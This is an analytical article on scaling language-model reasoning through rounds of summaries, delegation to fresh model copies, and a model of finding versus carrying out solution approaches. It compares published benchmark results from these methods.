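Let *x* be the problem, *R*ₜ the reasoning in round *t* and *S*ₜ the summary written after it. The same model π writes both, using one prompt for reasoning (*I*_R) and another for summarising (*I*_S):

$$R_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I_R,\,x,\,S_{t-1}),\qquad S_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I_S,\,x,\,R_t,\,S_{t-1}).$$

The first summary, *S*₀, is empty, so round one is an ordinary attempt. The final answer comes from the last round. Wu and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of summary per round, so 12 rounds provide 192,000 tokens of reasoning. The model's context never contains more than the problem, one summary and the current trace. This also makes generation faster, because each new token takes more computation to generate when more text comes before it. Twelve rounds need very roughly a twelfth of the attention computation of one trace with the same total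 length.

The reasoning prompt includes a warning that the previous attempt may be wrong and suggests four options: verify it, prove the result another way, look for a different strategy, or continue from where it stopped. In one example, two squares share a corner and the model has to find the side of the second. According to the summary, every calculation had given the second square a side length of zero, and the model had then guessed √2 from "known similar problems". In the next round the model recalculated one corner, found a mistake in the earlier coordinates and reached the right answer, √3 − 1.

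### Why start from a summary?

Wu and colleagues rely on what they call a summarisation-generation asymmetry, where a model solves a problem more easily from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch. This differs from the verification-generation gap, which compares checking a solution with producing one.

A summary often contains the answer from the round before, so a model could match its earlier accuracy just by copying. Accuracy improves only if rounds correct more answers than they spoil. Suppose each round turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *a* and a right one into a wrong one with probability *b*. Accuracy then approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). A model that starts at 40%, with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, reaches 62% after 12 rounds and can't go above 67%. If *b* is also 0.10, it can't go above 50%. The procedure has no rule for stopping at a right answer, so it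 needs a model that recognises one and keeps it.

The untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct passed this test on HMMT, where its accuracy rose from 39.8% in one attempt to 56.7% after 12 rounds. When Wu and colleagues gave it the full previous trace instead of a summary, it reached 50.0% when told to refine the solution and 46.7% when told to check and correct it. Repeatedly adding "Wait, let me continue thinking" after its answer also gave 46.7%, and produced much repetition in later turns.

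The summary has to be detailed enough. Accuracy was lowest when the summary held only the previous answer, rose as it included more of the reasoning, and was highest at two paragraphs or more. Each round also has to be long enough to make progress worth summarising. Cutting rounds from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens made little difference to accuracy, although a fifth of the traces were then incomplete. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half were incomplete and accuracy fell substantially. Those summaries recorded such shallow progress that the model tended to start over.

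The model's ability to follow instructions also matters. When Wu and colleagues swapped in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialised reasoning model that is better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, the relative gain from working in rounds shrank. It shrank further when this model also wrote the summaries. The model sometimes ignored the summary it was given, and left out key details when writing its own.

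Some of the benefit may come from clearing away old text. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a list of 64 separate multiplications to do in order. In a single long trace, it got 46.9% right overall but under 5% of the last few, although these were no harder than the first ones and didn't depend on them. Cao and Xie then cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from at most 256 tokens of carried-over text, without training the model that did the multiplying.

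| Text carried over after each cut | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens, copied | 74.0% |
| Summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A rule-written note of which problems are done, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Copying the last few lines worked as well as an untrained summary on this task, because the model needs to know little more than its place in the list. On contest problems, however, accuracy levelled off near that of a single ordinary attempt when Wu and colleagues carried over the end of the trace with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A useful result from early in the trace is lost unless a summary preserves it.

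### Training a model to use its summaries

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to reason better from summaries. For each problem, the model first runs three rounds and produces three summaries. Training picks two of them at random and samples 8 rollouts from each, rewarding correct final answers. Writing *y* for the known answer and *z* for a rollout, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,S_t)}\big[r(y,z)\big],\qquad |z|\le H_R,$$

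where *H*_R is the 16,000-token limit. GRPO compares only rollouts that started from the same summary, so it favours those that made better use of it.

This can also produce a training signal on problems where ordinary attempts almost always fail. If a decent summary raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20, about a third of 8-rollout groups will contain at least one success. The summary serves a similar purpose to the partial solutions in *POPE*, except that the model wrote it without outside help.

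After the first pass through the data, training draws on a store of old summaries, called a replay buffer. It runs three more rounds from a stored summary, then replaces that summary with the new ones. The model can therefore practise round seven without regenerating rounds one to six. On AIME 2025, a second stage of training with the replay buffer raised accuracy by 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 points at 192,000. Without the buffer, the second stage added about 4 points at 192,000.

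The 16,000-token training limit applied to a single rollout. Even without the store, a rollout could follow three earlier rounds, for a total of about 64,000 tokens of reasoning on the same problem. With the store, each further pass through the data could add three more rounds. The tests still went well beyond the length of any single rollout, but the gap between training and testing was smaller than the comparison of 16,000 with 512,000 tokens suggests.

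Wu and colleagues tried to train the summaries too, rewarding each one by the share of later rollouts that succeeded. Training on this reward alone did not improve the model, and adding it to the usual objective made the result worse. They blame the reward, because an accurate summary of an attempt at a very hard problem still scores zero if the next round fails. Cao and Xie avoid this problem by not using answers. They reward a separate summarising model when the solver's next-token predictions given the summary stay close to those given the full trace. On AIME 2024–2026, their method beat ordinary reasoning by 10 points with 128,000 tokens.

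### How much of the gain comes from training?

The rise from 40% to nearly 70% on HMMT comes from both a new way of using the model and new training. Wu and colleagues' other results can be used to separate the two effects. The round-based scores below use 12 rounds for the two contests and 16 for the other tests. IMO-AnswerBench contains rewritten olympiad problems, and FrontierScience has questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Ordinary RL used the same training problems with a 32,000-token cap.

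| Model and procedure | AIME 2025 | HMMT Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, in rounds | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary RL, one attempt | 54.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary RL, in rounds | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained in rounds, used in rounds | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |
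| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one attempt | 81.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |

On HMMT, the procedure alone accounts for 16.9 of the 26.5 points gained, and training adds the other 9.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies 3.5 of those 9.6 points when the model it produces also works in rounds, so the special training adds 6.1, or about two problems out of 30. On IMO-AnswerBench, training adds more than the procedure does, 11.7 points compared with 5.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning supplies 7.1 of the 11.7.

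The science results weaken Wu and colleagues' claim that training in rounds teaches more general strategies than ordinary reinforcement learning. They based this claim on the ordinary model gaining nothing on science questions after training on mathematics. Its score did fall slightly when it had a single attempt, but when it worked in rounds it scored 33.5%, almost the same as the 34.1% scored by the model trained in rounds. Ordinary training had evidently taught it something useful for science that a single attempt did not bring out.

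The trained round-based model beats Qwen3-4B-Thinking on three of the four tests but remains 6.4 points behind on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues consider AIME the test most exposed to contamination, since the other three appeared after their base model and training data. Contamination could therefore explain part of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's lead on AIME. The round-based model also had the advantage of more tokens, at least 192,000 compared with about 81,000 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

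### Problems the base model never solved

Higher contest scores could come from sharpening. To test whether training did more than that, Wu and colleagues selected problems from the Omni-MATH collection that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 256 attempts. With 256,000 tokens per run, the trained model's pass@16 was nearly 35%, compared with 20% for the untrained model using the same procedure. The trained model's lead grew with the token budget for every pass@*k* they tested.

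Wu and colleagues interpret the untrained model's 20% as evidence that rounds can solve problems that repeated attempts can't, but they don't compare it with a fresh batch of ordinary attempts. Sixteen runs of 256,000 tokens use about 4.1 million tokens, as many as 256 ordinary attempts of 16,000. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in the original 256 attempts, and so being selected, and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256. A fresh batch might therefore have solved a similar share. On IMO-AnswerBench, one long run in rounds did beat a majority vote among 16 single attempts with the same total budget, but a vote can fail even when some of the attempts are right.

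The trained model's 15-point lead doesn't have this weakness, because both models attempted the same problems with the same procedure. It is good evidence that training made the extra rounds more productive. Wu and colleagues don't report a score for the ordinary RL model on these problems, so it is less certain that the training had to take place in rounds.

### Handing parts of a task to fresh copies

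A summary keeps each round short, but the model still works on the whole problem every time. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies systems that split the task. In a recursive language model, the long input is stored in a Python session instead of the model's context. The main model writes code to inspect the input, and the code can send small pieces to fresh copies of a model and collect their replies.

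Suppose the task is to count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place. The main model can write a loop that sends batches of questions to be labelled and then adds up the labels. If the list becomes eight times as long, the loop runs more times, but each copy still receives a batch of familiar size. The paper calls this "locally in-distribution" because each call resembles something in training, even though the whole task does not.

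The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often earned more reward on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Inside the recursive system, reward on the long tasks closely followed reward on the short ones. For tasks that code alone can solve, such as tracing links in a graph, a simpler system with Python but no extra model calls also generalised well. Delegation helped most when each piece needed a judgement about meaning.

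These results are about longer inputs more than longer reasoning. The largest increase, 64-fold, was in a retrieval task that grew from at most 64,000 tokens of text to as many as 4 million. A correct program may be no longer for the larger version, and a Python loop doesn't skip or repeat items because the input is longer. The experiment therefore supports training on short tasks when the same program works at every length, but most hard mathematics problems don't meet that condition.

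In another test, which comes closer to chaining, the researchers strung four different tasks together. The model had to solve each one to unlock the next, with two tries at each. RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned for the recursive system, solved these tasks 97.5% of the time when given them individually. If that rate held and errors were independent, it would complete at least 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one growing context, and 77.5% after further fine-tuning on examples of passing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself. The 97.5% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose tasks the model had done well on, but the difference between the two ways of working doesn't depend on that figure.

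Delegation didn't help by default. Merely advising RLM-27B to hand over the remaining tasks reduced its success rate to 47.2%. Giving each task a clean context also helps little if the model can't reliably solve the tasks separately. The original Qwen3.8-27B did so only 57.7% of the time, and the same fine-tuning on delegation reduced its share of completed chains from 19.3% to 9.9%.

### Finding an approach and carrying it out

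More reasoning can help in two ways: the model may come across a workable approach, or it may finish carrying out one it already has. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, model these separately. They divide an attempt into equal blocks of tokens. Let *p*(*k*) be the probability that the model first finds a workable approach in block *k*, and ε(ℓ) the probability that it then completes the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the block in which it found the approach. Its chance of success within *K* blocks is

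$$s(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k)\,\varepsilon(K-k+1).$$

For example, if the model finds an approach in block 3 of 8, it has six blocks to complete the proof. Hasan and colleagues also assume that the chance of finding an approach, α, is the same in every block until the model finds one, so *p*(*k*) = α(1 − α)^(*k*−1).

This lets us tell when one long attempt is better than many short ones. Suppose α is 10% and eight blocks are available.

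| Chance of completing the proof once an approach is found | One attempt of eight blocks | Eight attempts of one block |
|---|---|---|
| Certain within one block | 57% | 57% |
| Half within one block, certain within two | 55% | 34% |
| Half, however long the model continues | 28% | 34% |

In the first row, a long attempt is a series of independent guesses, as in the *p*ᵏ model, so splitting it makes no difference. In the second, continuing is much better because a short attempt often ends with a good idea half worked out. In the third, starting again is better because the model may be stuck with an approach it can't complete.

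To measure the second stage separately, Hasan and colleagues gave four commercial models 57 olympiad proof problems, each with a correct approach sketched in at most 25 words. Given the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within one block of 200,000 tokens and 168 within eight blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 113 to 153. Hasan and colleagues then combined these figures with the success rates of short unaided attempts to predict the results of long unaided ones. For Opus, the typical error was 2.9 solved attempts out of 171, compared with 7.2 for a formula that treats every block as a fresh guess. For GPT-5.5, the simpler formula did slightly better, as expected for a model that can almost always carry out a known approach within one block.

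They also took attempts that had failed after three blocks and allowed one more block. Opus solved 3 of 48 unaided and 20 of 48 when given the sketch before the extra block. GPT-5.4 solved 8 of 45 unaided and 29 with the sketch. Many of these attempts had failed more for lack of an idea than for lack of time. Training on easy problems might well make a model better at carrying out approaches it knows, but it is harder to see how it would teach the model an approach that no easy problem requires.

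Muse Spark 1.2 didn't fit the model's assumptions. It solved 34 of 71 selected problems when given the sketch at the start, but only 17 when given it after three failed blocks. Its failed reasoning seemed to hinder it. Restarting generally worked better than continuing for Muse, while continuing worked slightly better for Opus. A method that keeps the useful findings and discards the rest of the trace might suit a model like Muse, though nobody has tested it on such a model.

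### Does this confirm the hypothesis or replace it?

In *e3*, the model itself has to continue after a wrong answer, and reinforcement learning is meant to teach it to do so. In Reasoning Cache, a program starts the next round whatever the model has concluded, and the prompt includes suggestions to check the last attempt or try another strategy. Wu and colleagues doubt that training on a fixed set of problems can teach a model to chain indefinitely, so they "instead circumvent this challenge by altering the decoding algorithm".

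Their trained model still finished 98.75% of its HMMT traces within 16,000 tokens, almost the same as the 99.17% before training. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that the tendency to stop near the training length was very harmful on AIME, but here it could persist without mattering much, because stopping only ends the current round. The results therefore show that a system can keep improving far beyond the length of its training rollouts, but not that the model would do so in one continuous trace.

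They also don't test transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Wu and colleagues removed problems that the base model solved at least 70% of the time and added about 500 that it had never solved, so their recipe, if anything, favours harder problems.

The model still has to check and revise within each round, and the training seems to have taught it a fairly general way of doing so. Wu and colleagues tried their model in two other systems that feed earlier attempts back to it. One repeatedly merges pairs of solutions, and the other grades solutions and revises the best. Generating text in the ordinary way, the model scored 70.2% and 65.8% on HMMT in these systems, compared with 64.8% and 61.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It apparently got better at building on previous work, and not just at reading its own two-paragraph summaries.

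It is less clear how many rounds this skill lasts. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, applied the same kind of training to olympiad proofs. In the first round, their model did about as well as one with ordinary training. It did better in every later round, but its lead was largest within the first three, the number it had practised. The lead of Wu and colleagues' model kept growing with the budget. Their store of old summaries gave the model practice at later rounds, which may be why.

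Wu and colleagues expect summaries to help little on problems that require searching through many possibilities, because a useful summary would have to list everything already tried. In Countdown, for example, a long trace may contain dozens of failed equations, and a model that forgets them will try them again. The limit matters for this hypothesis because Countdown is also the task on which *e3* gives its clearest evidence that a model can learn to chain attempts for itself.
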